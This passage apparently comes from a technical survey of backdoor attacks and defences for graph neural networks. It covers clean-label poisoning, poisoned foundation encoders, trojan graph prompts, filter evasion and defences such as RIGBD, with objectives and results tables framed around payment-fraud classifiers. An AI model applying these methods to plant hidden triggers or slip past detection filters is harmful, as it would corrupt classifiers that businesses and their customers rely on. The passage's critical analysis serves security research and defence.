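$$\min_{\theta_g} \max_{\theta_d} \; L_T + \alpha L_D + \beta L_E, \qquad L_T = \sum_v e^{-p_v}\, \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde v), y_t\big)$$

$L_T$ is the usual attack loss with more weight on difficult hosts, and $p_v$ is the probability that the surrogate already assigns to the target class. $L_E$ encourages triggers that make different hosts' vectors similar to each other and to those of real target-class nodes. This resembles how GTA matches embeddings, but here the attacker trains only a surrogate and cannot alter the business's model directly.

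The researchers again used three-node triggers, attaching them to 10 nodes in Cora, 40 in Pubmed, 160 in Flickr and 565 in OGB-arxiv. That is twice as many poisoned nodes in Flickr and 3.5 times as many in OGB-arxiv as in the UGBA experiments. The success rates are again averages over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT.

| Attack success rate (%) | GTA, no defence | UGBA, no defence | DPGBA, no defence | GTA and UGBA, outliers removed | DPGBA, outliers removed |
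|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.6 | 95.1 | 96.7 | 0 | 93.9 |
| Pubmed | 88.1 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 0 | 91.8 |
| Flickr | 88.6 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 0 | 94.8 |
| OGB-arxiv | 92.5 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 0 | 92.4 |

DPGBA escapes detection with little loss of attack success. Without a defence, it does slightly worse than UGBA on OGB-arxiv and about as well or better on the other datasets. Increasing $\alpha$, which makes the triggers look more natural, lowered success on Flickr without a defence. The researchers suggest increasing $\beta$ as well.

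Each of these attacks evades the filter it was designed to evade, but may not evade others. In a later test on OGB-arxiv with correct training labels, DPGBA had a success rate of 17.4% after edge pruning, while UGBA had 62.3%. The outlier detector, however, removed all of UGBA's triggers. A business would probably stop more attacks by using both filters than by using either alone, though an attacker could train triggers to pass both.

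### Several target classes at once

An attacker may want to choose among several labels at the time of the attack. This could matter for a classifier that sorts customers or products into many categories, but it makes no difference for one that only separates fraud from legitimate payments. *Krait* (2024), which studies attacks through graph prompts, reports that earlier work by Xu and colleagues covered only a few target classes, such as two or four.

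Node-level attacks become much weaker as the number of targets grows. In *Attack by Yourself*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended UGBA by training a separate generator for each target class on Flickr, which has seven classes.

| Target classes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA's success rate, no defence (%) | 99.7 | 98.1 | 65.5 | 49.2 | 34.6 | 29.9 | 24.7 |
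| UGBA's success rate, edge pruning (%) | 99.4 | 99.0 | 66.0 | 49.5 | 37.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 |

With seven targets, the attack does only about ten points better than picking a class at random. Pruning makes little difference, so the triggers survive, but the model often matches them to the wrong target classes. Li and colleagues attribute this to the generators, which are small networks with no information about how different subgraphs affect each class.

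Their own attack, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses a pool of real subgraphs instead. The attacker takes several hundred subgraphs from the network, attaches each of them to the same set of representative hosts, and measures the average change in the class probabilities predicted by a clean GCN:

$$\text{APS}_t = \frac{1}{|V_P|} \sum_{v \in V_P} \Big( f_{\theta_c}\big(a(v, t)\big) - f_{\theta_c}(v) \Big)$$

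Here $t$ is a candidate subgraph and $a(v,t)$ is the host with that subgraph attached. A subgraph that strongly raises the probability of one class becomes a trigger for that class. For each host, a selection step then picks a suitable trigger from the pool $P_k$ for the desired class $y_k$. The attacker optimises the pools together, again against a surrogate trained on the poisoned network:

$$\min_{P} \sum_{v} \sum_{k} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(a(v, P_k)), y_k\big)$$

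Since the subgraphs come from the network itself, their features should look normal to an outlier detector. Li and colleagues report that the attack works on several architectures and against several defences. However, the selection step favours subgraphs that already influence a clean model, so part of the effect should appear even without poisoning.

The attack in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* also avoids a generator, for a similar reason. It takes subgraphs around nodes of the target class, clusters them, and starts from the most representative ones. Khan and colleagues got three triggers with separate targets to work in one classifier of whole graphs, so the difficulty with several targets seems to come partly from how an attack makes its triggers.

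### Why correct labels weaken a trigger

All the node-level attacks described so far give poisoned hosts a false label. That is realistic if labels come from user reports, but many businesses have their own experts label the data. In a clean-label attack, the supplier can't change any labels but can attach triggers to nodes that really belong to the target class.

The model learns a trigger more strongly when the host node's ordinary features don't already predict its label. If a legitimate account is labelled "fraud", the trigger explains the label better than the account's features and neighbours do. If the account really is fraudulent, the model can predict the label without using the trigger. The gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the model's score for the labelled class has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that class. A correctly labelled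 host with $p = 0.95$ therefore produces a training signal of 0.05, while a falsely labelled one with $p = 0.05$ produces a signal of 0.95, which is 19 times as strong.

Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, measured the effect by restricting earlier attacks to hosts from the target class. On Pubmed with 100 hosts, GTA succeeded 38.4% of the time, UGBA 71.1% and DPGBA 64.2%. The same three attacks had reached 88% to 93% with false labels and only 40 hosts in the DPGBA experiments, though the data splits differed. Tripling the hosts to 300 changed the clean-label rates by less than half a percentage point, evidently because the model can classify the hosts without the trigger.

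The researchers conclude that existing attacks generally fail under this restriction. That seems too strong for UGBA, because a trigger that works seven times in ten might still be useful to a fraudster, even allowing for Pubmed's high baseline.

To examine the cause, they used an explanation method to find the nodes that most influenced each prediction for a poisoned host, and calculated how often trigger nodes were among the top three. On Cora, the share was 21.0% for GTA, 33.8% for DPGBA and 42.4% for UGBA, in the same order as their success rates on Pubmed. They also prove a bound on the probability that a host with a trigger receives the target label:

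$$P\big(f(v) = y_t\big) \le 2d \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\deg(v)\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\|\mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_v}\|_2^2}{2\,d\,S^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\gamma$ is the trigger's share of the important nodes, $\mu_{y_t}$ and $\mu_{y_v}$ are the average features of the target class and the host's own class, and $S$ is the largest feature value. The bound rises with $\gamma$, as it must for the argument to hold, and is lower for hosts with many neighbours.

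However, the theorem's bound is too loose to explain the measured rates. The two averages can differ by at most $2S$ in each feature, so the exponent can't be larger than $2 \deg(v)(1-\gamma)^2$. For a Cora node with four neighbours and 1,443 features, the right-hand side is above 1 even with a trigger share of 12.3%, the lowest in the experiment. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound gives no information about such a node, and the measured shares are better evidence than the theorem.

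### Making the model depend on the trigger

In *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (Xing, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the trigger consists of feature values copied from nodes of the target class. The largest values worked better than the smallest or random ones. But such values are probably typical of the class, so they might also influence a clean model's predictions.

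The attack by Zhang, Ma and Dai, called Ba-Logic, starts by choosing target-class hosts that a clean GCN finds hard to classify. It gives each candidate the score

$$U(v) = \big(1 - p(y_t \mid v)\big) - \sum_{j} p(y_j \mid v) \log p(y_j \mid v)$$

The first part of the score is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability, and the second is high when the model is unsure which class to choose. With two classes, a host scores 0.25 if the model gives the target class a 95% probability and 1.19 if it gives 50%. The training signal from the second host is ten times as strong, so it pushes the model more toward learning the trigger.

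Ba-Logic then trains its generator to make the surrogate pay more attention to the trigger than to the host's real neighbours. It measures the importance of node $j$ by the gradient of the target-class score with respect to that node's features, $S_j = \|\partial \hat y_t / \partial x_j\|_2$. A general explanation tool would need its own optimisation for each prediction, which would be too slow to repeat throughout training. The additional loss is

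$$L_A = \sum_v \max\Big(0,\; T - \Big(\sum_{g \in \text{trigger}} S_g - \sum_{c \in N(v)} S_c\Big)\Big)$$

where $N(v)$ here includes all the clean nodes that can affect the host's prediction. The loss reaches zero once the trigger's total importance exceeds theirs by the margin $T$. Without this limit, the attacker could keep increasing the gradients indefinitely and ruin the model's ordinary performance. Networks with more neighbours per node need a larger margin, as one would expect from the averaging formula.

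The full objective adds $L_A$ to an attack loss and a similarity constraint like UGBA's:

$$\min_{\theta_g} \sum_v \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde v), y_t\big) + L_U + \beta L_A$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{v \in V_L \setminus V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(v), y_v\big) + \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde v), y_v\big)$$

$L_U$ rewards similarity between linked nodes. In the second line, the poisoned hosts keep their own labels $y_v$, whereas UGBA assigns them $y_t$.

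The main experiments compared Ba-Logic with two earlier clean-label attacks and with clean-label versions of other attacks. One of the earlier clean-label attacks, by Xu and Picek in 2022, attaches random subgraphs, and the other, by Fan and Dai in 2024, attaches a single node. These are the results on a GCN:

| Attack success rate (%) | Random subgraph | Single node | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | Ba-Logic |
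|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.2 | 34.8 | 32.5 | 68.3 | 59.6 | 98.5 |
| Pubmed | 22.2 | 37.5 | 38.8 | 71.2 | 64.2 | 96.8 |
| Flickr | 0.0 | 39.5 | 48.1 | 66.5 | 69.7 | 99.98 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.01 | 25.6 | 37.2 | 69.7 | 59.0 | 98.0 |

Ba-Logic reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points on every dataset. Its triggers, trained only against a GCN, also worked on GAT and GIN, with success rates from 94.9% to 100%. As with GTA, the main results do not include a test of the same triggers on a clean model.

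Despite its similarity constraint, the attack also works on networks with low homophily, where linked nodes often belong to different classes. On four such networks, it succeeded between 93.7% and 99.1% of the time, depending on the network and architecture. Payment networks may also have low homophily, since fraudsters deal with honest customers. If so, pruning edges between dissimilar nodes could remove much of the evidence of fraud.

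Zhang, Ma and Dai also adapted Ba-Logic to whole graphs, where it replaces some of a graph's nodes with the trigger. The attack succeeded on 92.2% of graphs in MUTAG (a small set of molecules), 96.2% in NCI1 and 89.7% in PROTEINS. But the classifiers were rather weak, with only 61% to 72% accuracy on clean graphs.

On OGB-arxiv, Ba-Logic kept a success rate of 96.8% against edge pruning and 93.2% against RIGBD, a defence designed for graph backdoors. RIGBD reduced the success rates of the clean-label versions of UGBA and DPGBA to below 0.2%. The researchers also devised four defences against their own attack. The best, which penalises a model for relying too heavily on a few nodes, lowered the success rate to 80.1%. Their main comparison doesn't include outlier detection, which had removed all of UGBA's triggers. Ba-Logic's similarity constraint also ignores the size of the features.

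## Graph foundation models and prompts from outside suppliers

The attacks on single nodes alter a graph that the business will train on. A business with very few labels may do little training and instead download an encoder and adapt it with a handful of examples. GTA, the 2021 forerunner of attacks on such encoders, needed labelled graphs from the business's own task, which the supplier of a general-purpose encoder may not have.

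A graph foundation model is an encoder that a supplier pre-trains on graphs from several domains, such as citation networks and shopping records, so that others can adapt it to new graphs. The pre-training is usually self-supervised, so it needs no labels. In contrastive learning, for example, the supplier makes a slightly altered copy of each graph by adding or removing edges, then trains the encoder to give the two versions similar embeddings and different graphs dissimilar ones. The supplier controls the data, the training and the weights, while the business that adapts the encoder adds only a few labelled examples and a classifier.

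Graph prompt learning adapts an encoder with little compute, because the business leaves the encoder's weights frozen and learns only a prompt. In GraphPrompt, the prompt is a vector that multiplies every node's embedding before pooling. In All-in-one, which some papers call ProG, the prompt is a small subgraph of learned nodes linked to the input graph. A small classifier, the task header, then picks the label. A business that learns its own prompt depends on outsiders only for the encoder. If it also downloads the prompt and header, it depends on whoever made those too, even if the encoder comes from a reputable source.

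### A poisoned encoder with honest prompts

*Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) studies a supplier who controls the pre-training but knows nothing about the business's data, labels or choice of prompt. Without labels, the supplier can't link a trigger to a class, so the paper's attack, CrossBA, links it to a place in the embedding space, the embedding of the trigger itself.

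The trigger is a triangle of three nodes, which the supplier attaches to a random node of each pre-training graph. Let $f_\theta$ be the altered encoder, $g_t$ the trigger, $m(G; g_t)$ the graph $G$ with the trigger attached, and $D$ the pre-training graphs. The backdoor loss is

$$\ell_{\text{bdk}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{G \in D} \Big[ -\text{sim}\big(f_\theta(m(G; g_t)),\, f_\theta(g_t)\big) + \lambda\, \text{sim}\big(f_\theta(m(G; g_t)),\, f_\theta(G)\big) \Big]$$

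Minimising it moves the embedding of every graph containing the trigger towards the trigger's own embedding and away from where the clean graph would be. The full objective adds the usual contrastive loss, a term that keeps clean graphs where an unaltered encoder would put them, and a term that makes the trigger's features resemble those of the node it attaches to. The supplier alternates between updating the trigger's features and updating the encoder's weights, as in GTA.

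When the business later trains a classifier, the trigger's embedding will fall within the region of some class, and that class becomes the target. The attacker doesn't choose the target, so a fraudster who bought such a trigger might find that it makes payments look fraudulent, although a single test payment would probably reveal this.

The researchers tested CrossBA with three prompt methods and two architectures. In the test closest to a real supplier's position, they pre-trained the encoder on Photo, a network of Amazon products that customers often buy together, and adapted it to Cora and another citation network, CiteSeer. In all 24 combinations of method, architecture and task, at least 99% of inputs with the trigger were assigned to the trigger's class. Clean accuracy was at most 4 points lower than with an unaltered encoder. In one case it was 15 points higher, which suggests that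 accuracy varied considerably between training runs. Two versions of an earlier attack, which target a fixed point in the embedding space, had success rates from 0% to 100% and often lowered accuracy by 30 points or more.

Lyu and colleagues also use a mathematical bound to argue that prompts help a backdoor transfer. A good prompt brings the embeddings of the business's graphs closer to those of the pre-training graphs, and it should do the same for graphs that contain the trigger. This is plausible, but the business tunes the prompt only on clean graphs, and the bound doesn't guarantee that graphs with the trigger will move in the same way.

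The trigger may also be hard to produce. The researchers compress each node's features to 100 numbers so that one encoder can process all the datasets, and the attacker has to define the trigger in this compressed form. An attacker would then need to write a paper or list a product whose original features compress to the right values. The experiments don't show whether that is possible.

### Choosing the label without knowing the labels

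*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues; preprint November 2025, AAAI 2026) presents GFM-BA, an attack that is meant to let the attacker control the label. Its three parts deal with effectiveness, stealth and persistence.

To make the attack effective, the attacker prepares many target embeddings instead of one. The attacker computes the embeddings of all pre-training nodes and picks 500 as prototypes by farthest-point sampling, which starts from any point and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. This spreads the prototypes widely, so at least one should fall within each of the business's future classes. Once the classifier is in use, the attacker tries a few triggers, observes the results and keeps a prototype that produces the desired label. The researchers suggest that public rankings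 could provide this feedback for papers, and fake user accounts could provide it for products. They don't say how many attempts are necessary. If the prototypes were divided evenly among ten classes, finding one for a particular class would take ten attempts on average.

For stealth, a small neural network designs a separate trigger for each node. It receives the features $x_i$ of the node under attack and the chosen prototype $e_j$, and returns the features of the trigger, which is again a triangle:

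$$x^{\text{tri}}_{ij} = \text{MLP}\big([x_i \,\|\, e_j]\big)$$

The attacker trains this generator with two losses. With $\phi$ as the encoder and $\tilde G_{ij}$ as the graph after the trigger has been attached to node $i$, they are

$$L_{\text{eff}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\text{sim}\big(\phi(\tilde G_{ij}),\, e_j\big)\big], \qquad L_{\text{ste}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\text{sim}\big(x_i,\, x^{\text{tri}}_{ij}\big)\big]$$

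$L_{\text{eff}}$ rewards triggers that move the node to the prototype, and $L_{\text{ste}}$ rewards triggers that resemble the node.

Persistence is harder, because the business may fine-tune the encoder and thereby change how it responds to the trigger. The researchers fine-tuned a two-layer GCN on Cora and found that most weights barely changed, while a few changed a lot. They therefore want triggers whose effect depends on the stable weights. Since the attacker doesn't have the business's data, the attack blends pairs of pre-training graphs to imitate unfamiliar ones. It then estimates the sensitivity of each weight $\theta_k$ with a formula from model pruning:

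$$I(\theta_k) = \Big(g_k \theta_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\, \theta_k H_k \Theta\Big)^2$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the pre-training loss on the blended graphs, $H_k$ is the matching row of second derivatives and $\Theta$ is the full set of weights. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were removed. The attacker adds random noise to the most sensitive weights (apparently the top 20%), typically about a tenth of each weight's size, and makes five such noisy copies of the encoder. The persistence loss is the variance plus the mean of $L_{\text{eff}}$ over these copies:

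$$L_{\text{per}} = \text{Var}\big(\{L_{\text{eff}}^{(i)}\}\big) + \text{Mean}\big(\{L_{\text{eff}}^{(i)}\}\big)$$

With only two copies, a trigger that reached a similarity of 1.0 on one and 0.6 on the other would score 0.04 − 0.8 = −0.76. A trigger that reached 0.9 on both would score −0.9, which is better. So the generator learns to avoid triggers that work only while the sensitive weights keep their exact values.

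### No change to the released weights

The attacker uses the noisy copies only while training the generator. Although Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who releases a compromised model, their algorithm starts from a finished encoder, keeps it frozen and outputs only the trigger generator. They also say that the attack doesn't modify the encoder's parameters and instead uses "latent backdoor logic" already present in it.

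A checksum therefore does not protect against GFM-BA, which works even when the business's file exactly matches the published one. The attack also does not require a dishonest supplier, because anyone who has the encoder and its pre-training graphs could train the generator. Training took the researchers 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU.

GFM-BA leaves the encoder unaltered, so it is closer to an adversarial attack than to a backdoor. Its advantage over an ordinary adversarial attack is that a trained generator can produce triggers for new nodes without a new search each time. The researchers criticise CrossBA for amounting to an adversarial attack because it can't choose the label, but CrossBA, unlike GFM-BA, plants something in the encoder.

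### Success before and after fine-tuning

The researchers attacked three foundation models. GCOPE links graphs from different domains through artificial nodes during pre-training, MDGPT adapts to new domains with two kinds of prompt, and SAMGPT adds learned tokens that describe a graph's structure. The data were Cora, CiteSeer, Pubmed, Photo and a second Amazon network, Computers. Each model was pre-trained on four of these and adapted to the fifth with five-shot learning, which normally means five labelled nodes per class. These are the success rates when the attacker wants a particular label:

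| Attack success rate (%) | Cora (7 classes) | CiteSeer (6) | Pubmed (3) | Photo (8) | Computers (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCOPE | 90.4 | 89.1 | 100 | 84.5 | 78.5 |
| MDGPT | 96.6 | 99.4 | 100 | 97.7 | 93.2 |
| SAMGPT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |

The attacker in these tests knew more about the domain than the description suggests. The encoder had already been trained on two other citation networks when Cora was the new dataset, and on the Computers dataset when Photo was new. An encoder trained only on citation and product graphs might be harder to attack when it is used on payment or molecule graphs.

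CrossBA scored between 8% and 33% in the same test because the researchers averaged success rates over all possible target classes. Its trigger always leads to one class, so this averaging divides its success rate by the number of classes. On Cora, which has seven classes, a 100% success rate with GCOPE becomes 14.29%. GFM-BA's large lead reflects its ability to choose among labels, which CrossBA does not attempt.

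The fine-tuning test used the easier goal of sending all nodes to any single class. It covered three datasets and two models, but not GCOPE.

| Attack success rate (%) | CrossBA, frozen encoder | CrossBA, fine-tuned | GFM-BA, frozen encoder | GFM-BA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMGPT, Cora | 95.2 | 90.5 | 100 | 98.7 |
| SAMGPT, Photo | 96.8 | 87.4 | 100 | 96.0 |
| SAMGPT, Computers | 92.0 | 91.4 | 100 | 98.6 |
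| MDGPT, Cora | 95.1 | 93.8 | 100 | 99.3 |
| MDGPT, Photo | 82.6 | 78.0 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| MDGPT, Computers | 82.0 | 79.6 | 99.2 | 98.4 |

GFM-BA's success rate fell by at most 4 points after fine-tuning, but little of this resilience comes from the persistence loss. When Luo and colleagues removed that loss, the attack on SAMGPT still succeeded 94.2% of the time on Photo and 96.4% on Computers after fine-tuning, only about 2 points below the rates in the table. Even CrossBA, which has no such protection, lost less than 10 points. More likely, the attacks survive because fine-tuning on so few examples hardly changes an encoder. A business that fine-tunes on thousands of labels might weaken the trigger more. It is also unknown whether the attacker still controls which label a node receives, since a small shift could leave the node in some fixed class but not the one the attacker wanted.

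Making the backdoor more persistent also makes its triggers easier to remove. When the researchers raised the weight on the persistence loss from 0.01 to 1, attack success on Photo after fine-tuning rose from 94.0% to 98.2%, but attack success after a defender pruned edges between dissimilar nodes fell from 88.4% to 76.2%.

The same experiments give a less favourable picture of CrossBA's effect on ordinary predictions. GFM-BA leaves the encoder unchanged, so its clean accuracy is the same as an unpoisoned model's. Against that baseline, CrossBA lowered MDGPT's clean accuracy by 11 to 23 points, depending on the dataset, and that of the other two models by less than 5. A business that checked accuracy before accepting the encoder would have a fair chance of rejecting the poisoned MDGPT.

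### A clean encoder with a trojan prompt

A supplier of prompts controls much less of the model, because it cannot change the encoder. In *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume that a reputable organisation publishes the encoder and that the attacker offers a ready-made prompt and task header for it. Unlike the attackers in CrossBA and GFM-BA, this one knows the business's task and has its data. The attacker can poison as many nodes as needed, since no one else receives the poisoned graph.

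A prompt can carry a backdoor even when the encoder is clean. Suppose the encoder gives a node the embedding (1.0, 0.1), a trigger changes it to (1.0, 0.6), the prompt multiplies each coordinate, and the header picks the class with the larger result. With a benign prompt of (1, 1), both versions of the node belong to class one. A trojan prompt of (1, 3) turns the embeddings into (1.0, 0.3) and (1.0, 1.8), so the clean node stays in class one and the node with the trigger moves to class two. The trigger changes the encoder's output by the same amount in both cases, but the trojan prompt triples that change.

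The attack, TGPA, begins by training an honest prompt and header for good accuracy. A generator then produces a trigger for each node from its embedding, and the attacker trains the prompt, header and generator in turn. Let $f_\theta(v; p)$ be the frozen encoder's output for node $v$ with prompt $p$, $h$ the header, $\tilde v$ a node with its trigger, $V_L$ the clean labelled nodes and $V_P$ the poisoned ones. The two basic losses are

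$$L_c(p) = \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell\big(h(f_\theta(v; p)),\, y_v\big), \qquad L_b(p) = \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell\big(h(f_\theta(\tilde v; p)),\, y_t\big)$$

$L_c$ is low when clean nodes get their correct labels, and $L_b$ is low when nodes with triggers get the target label $y_t$. To prepare for fine-tuning, the attacker treats it as an unknown change $\delta$ to the prompt and trains against the worst change of limited size:

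$$\min_{p,\,h}\; L_c(p) + \lambda L_b(p + \delta^*), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L_b(p + \delta)$$

GFM-BA pursues the same end with random noise on the encoder's weights, while TGPA searches for the most harmful change to the prompt.

With a GCN encoder and seven-node triggers, TGPA succeeded on 88% to 94% of nodes under GraphPrompt and on 72% to 100% under All-in-one. It succeeded on 71% to 82% under GPPT, which turns classification into predicting a link between a node and a label. Clean accuracy was at most 3 points lower than with a prompt without a backdoor. Older attacks that poisoned only the header succeeded on less than 40% of nodes under GraphPrompt. Under GPPT, however, one that used random subgraphs reached 63.6% on CiteSeer, compared with 73.6% for TGPA, so much of TGPA's success there may not depend on the prompt.

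Lin and colleagues then let the business adapt what it had received. For GraphPrompt, the success rates were:

| Attack success rate (%) | Prompt and header as supplied | Header fine-tuned | Business's own header | Header fine-tuned, no protection against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.3 | 76.3 | 81.0 | 41.0 |
| CiteSeer | 94.2 | 78.1 | 87.5 | 45.2 |
| Pubmed | 88.3 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 37.6 |

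The researchers say the drop after fine-tuning the header is less than 5%, but their figures show drops of 14 to 16 points. The protection still makes a far bigger difference here than in GFM-BA, since attack success falls below 50% without it.

Fine-tuning only the prompt reduced the attack's success on Cora only slightly, from 91.3% to 89.7%. When the business fine-tuned both parts, success fell to 80.1%. Replacing the header didn't remove the backdoor either. GraphPrompt's header has no weights. It averages the embeddings of the labelled nodes in each class and assigns a new node to the class with the most similar average. Even when the business computes these averages from clean nodes, the trojan prompt can still place a node with a trigger near the target class.

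### Which part the business has to trust

CrossBA requires the business to trust the encoder, and TGPA requires it to trust the prompt. Using a trusted supplier isn't enough to prevent GFM-BA, because the attack works on a clean encoder.

| | CrossBA | GFM-BA | TGPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Encoder's weights | Nothing the business receives | Prompt and header |
| What the attacker needs | Control of pre-training | The encoder, its pre-training graphs and feedback from the live classifier | The encoder and the business's task and data |
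| Can the attacker choose the label? | No | Yes, after some attempts | Yes |
| Does a checksum on the encoder help? | Only if an honest version exists to compare it with | No | No, because the encoder is genuine |
| Success after edge pruning | Above 70% in its own tests, 35% to 91% in those of Luo and colleagues | 81% to 100% | 91% to 94% |

Edge pruning is the only trigger defence that all three teams tested. Lyu and colleagues ruled out two others, including the vote over random samples that Zhang's team had proposed, because both would require the business to train the encoder. In the later tests, pruning helped most against CrossBA, probably because its one fixed trigger can't resemble nodes from every domain. When Luo and colleagues gave GFM-BA a fixed trigger too, its success rate against SAMGPT with pruning applied fell from 86.0% to 69.0% on Photo and from 84.6% to 53.2% on Computers.

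Pruning made TGPA slightly more successful, but it also hurt clean accuracy more with the trojan prompt than with an honest one. On Pubmed, clean accuracy fell from 70.4% to 62.4% with the trojan prompt but rose from 71.0% to 71.4% with the honest prompt. On Cora, it fell by 4.6 points with the trojan prompt and 0.9 points with the honest one. A business might be able to use an unusually large loss of accuracy after pruning as a warning sign, though two datasets are too few to rely on.

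None of the three teams tested outlier removal, which eliminated UGBA's triggers in the node-level experiments. It might work against GFM-BA too, since GFM-BA's stealth loss also does not depend on the size of a trigger's features.

A business can avoid trojan prompts if it has enough labels to train its own. With the 100 labelled nodes per class that Lin and colleagues used, a clean GraphPrompt prompt and header reached 73.7% accuracy on Cora, compared with 73.2% for the trojan pair. A business with the same labels would therefore have gained no accuracy by downloading the trojan pair.

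## Removing a backdoor when the business holds the training graph

A business that trains its own classifier doesn't need to trust anyone else's encoder or prompt, but it may still buy its training data or collect it from users. It can train as many test models on the suspect data as it likes. Because the ordinary-looking triggers of UGBA and DPGBA can evade earlier filters, most newer defences look for effects that a trigger must have for the backdoor to work.

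### Dropping edges at random

The model's prediction for a falsely labelled host depends on the trigger, so cutting the link between host and trigger should change that prediction a great deal. An ordinary node usually has several neighbours that support its label, so losing one changes its prediction little. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used this difference to build a defence called RIGBD, described in *Robustness-Inspired Defense Against Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*. Several of them had also designed DPGBA.

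The business first trains a classifier on the suspect graph, backdoor included. It could then remove each node's neighbours one at a time, but that is slow in dense networks. It also fails when two edges connect a trigger to its host, because the second edge keeps the backdoor working. RIGBD instead removes every edge independently with probability $\beta$, repeats this $K$ times and adds up the changes in each node's prediction:

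$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}\big(p_i,\, p_i^k\big)$$

Here $p_i$ gives the class probabilities for node $i$ on the full graph, $p_i^k$ gives them on the $k$-th thinned graph, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and larger the more they differ. The researchers used $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 20$. On average, a single trigger edge is missing from ten of the 20 thinned graphs, and both edges of a pair are missing from five.

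During this test, RIGBD leaves a node's own features out of the averaging. If it included them, losing neighbours would shift the average towards those features and change ordinary predictions too.

Suppose a model averages one number over a node's neighbours and turns the average $a$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-a})$ that the account is genuine. A poisoned host has four ordinary neighbours with the value −1 and a trigger node with the value 14. A real genuine account has neighbours with the values 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Both average 2, so the model gives both a probability of 0.88. Three rounds of edge dropping separate them:

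| Neighbours removed | Poisoned host: average | Probability | KL | Genuine account: average | Probability | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two | −1 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.84 | 0.006 |
| First two | 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 2.33 | 0.91 | 0.005 |
| First two and last | −1 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Score $s$ | | | 1.79 | | | 0.012 |

The poisoned host scores about 150 times as high, mostly because of the two rounds in which it lost its trigger.

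RIGBD ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the top node as the target class. It then goes down the list until two nodes in a row have labels other than the target, and treats the nodes above that point as poisoned. The top node always qualifies, so this rule flags at least one node even in clean data. It also assumes a single target class.

### Why deleting the poison is not enough

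The business could delete the suspect nodes and retrain, but a clean model may still respond to some triggers. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora without any triggers, it gave the target label to 34.7% of test nodes carrying DPGBA's triggers, compared with the 14.3% expected from guessing among the seven classes. On OGB-arxiv, the figures were 5.4% for the clean model and 2.5% for guessing. DPGBA's triggers resemble the neighbours of real target-class nodes, so they provide some evidence for that class even without a backdoor.

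RIGBD therefore keeps the suspects $V_S$ and trains a new model $f$ to avoid giving them the target label $y_t$:

$$\min_f \; \sum_{v \in V_S} \log f(v)_{y_t} \;+ \sum_{v \in V_L \setminus V_S} \ell\big(f(v), y_v\big)$$

The first sum falls as the model becomes less confident that the suspects belong to the target class, and the second is the usual classification loss on the other labelled nodes. This unlearning step helps most when detection is poor. With only two rounds and a tenth of the edges dropped, RIGBD found 17.4% of the poisoned hosts on OGB-arxiv. Deleting those hosts left DPGBA with a success rate of about 80%, while unlearning reduced it to 1.9%, presumably because the hosts RIGBD missed carried similar triggers.

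With the standard settings, RIGBD reduced the success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv from 75–99% to 0.01% or less. Clean accuracy was at most 0.9 points lower than without the defence, and often slightly higher.

These success rates are lower than a clean model's, so the defended model has probably learned to treat a trigger as evidence against the target class. An attacker might therefore be able to make the model reject a competitor's genuine account by attaching the trigger to it, and the attack success rate would not measure this.

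### RIGBD in later tests

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) and *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan and Chen, May 2026) both retested RIGBD before presenting their own defences. Their results for RIGBD differ widely, even for the same attack on the same dataset.

| Attack success rate under RIGBD (%) | Original test | Yang, Tang and colleagues | Pan and Chen |
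|---|---|---|---|
| Cora: poisoned hosts | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Cora: GTA / UGBA / DPGBA | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 57.7 / 92.5 / 75.5 | 9.7 / 13.2 / 12.4 |
| Pubmed: poisoned hosts | 160 | 40 | 160 |
| Pubmed: GTA / UGBA / DPGBA | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 77.9 / 95.5 / 95.9 | 2.3 / 11.8 / 1.6 |
| OGB-arxiv: poisoned hosts | 565 | 565 | 565 |
| OGB-arxiv: GTA / UGBA / DPGBA | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 94.6 / 0.0 / 61.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

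Yang, Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to the strength of the attack. When they cut the number of UGBA's hosts from 40 to 10 and relaxed the similarity requirement for its triggers, the attack's success rate against RIGBD rose from 0.4% to 92.4%. That may explain the results on Cora and Pubmed, where they poisoned a quarter as many hosts as the original test did.

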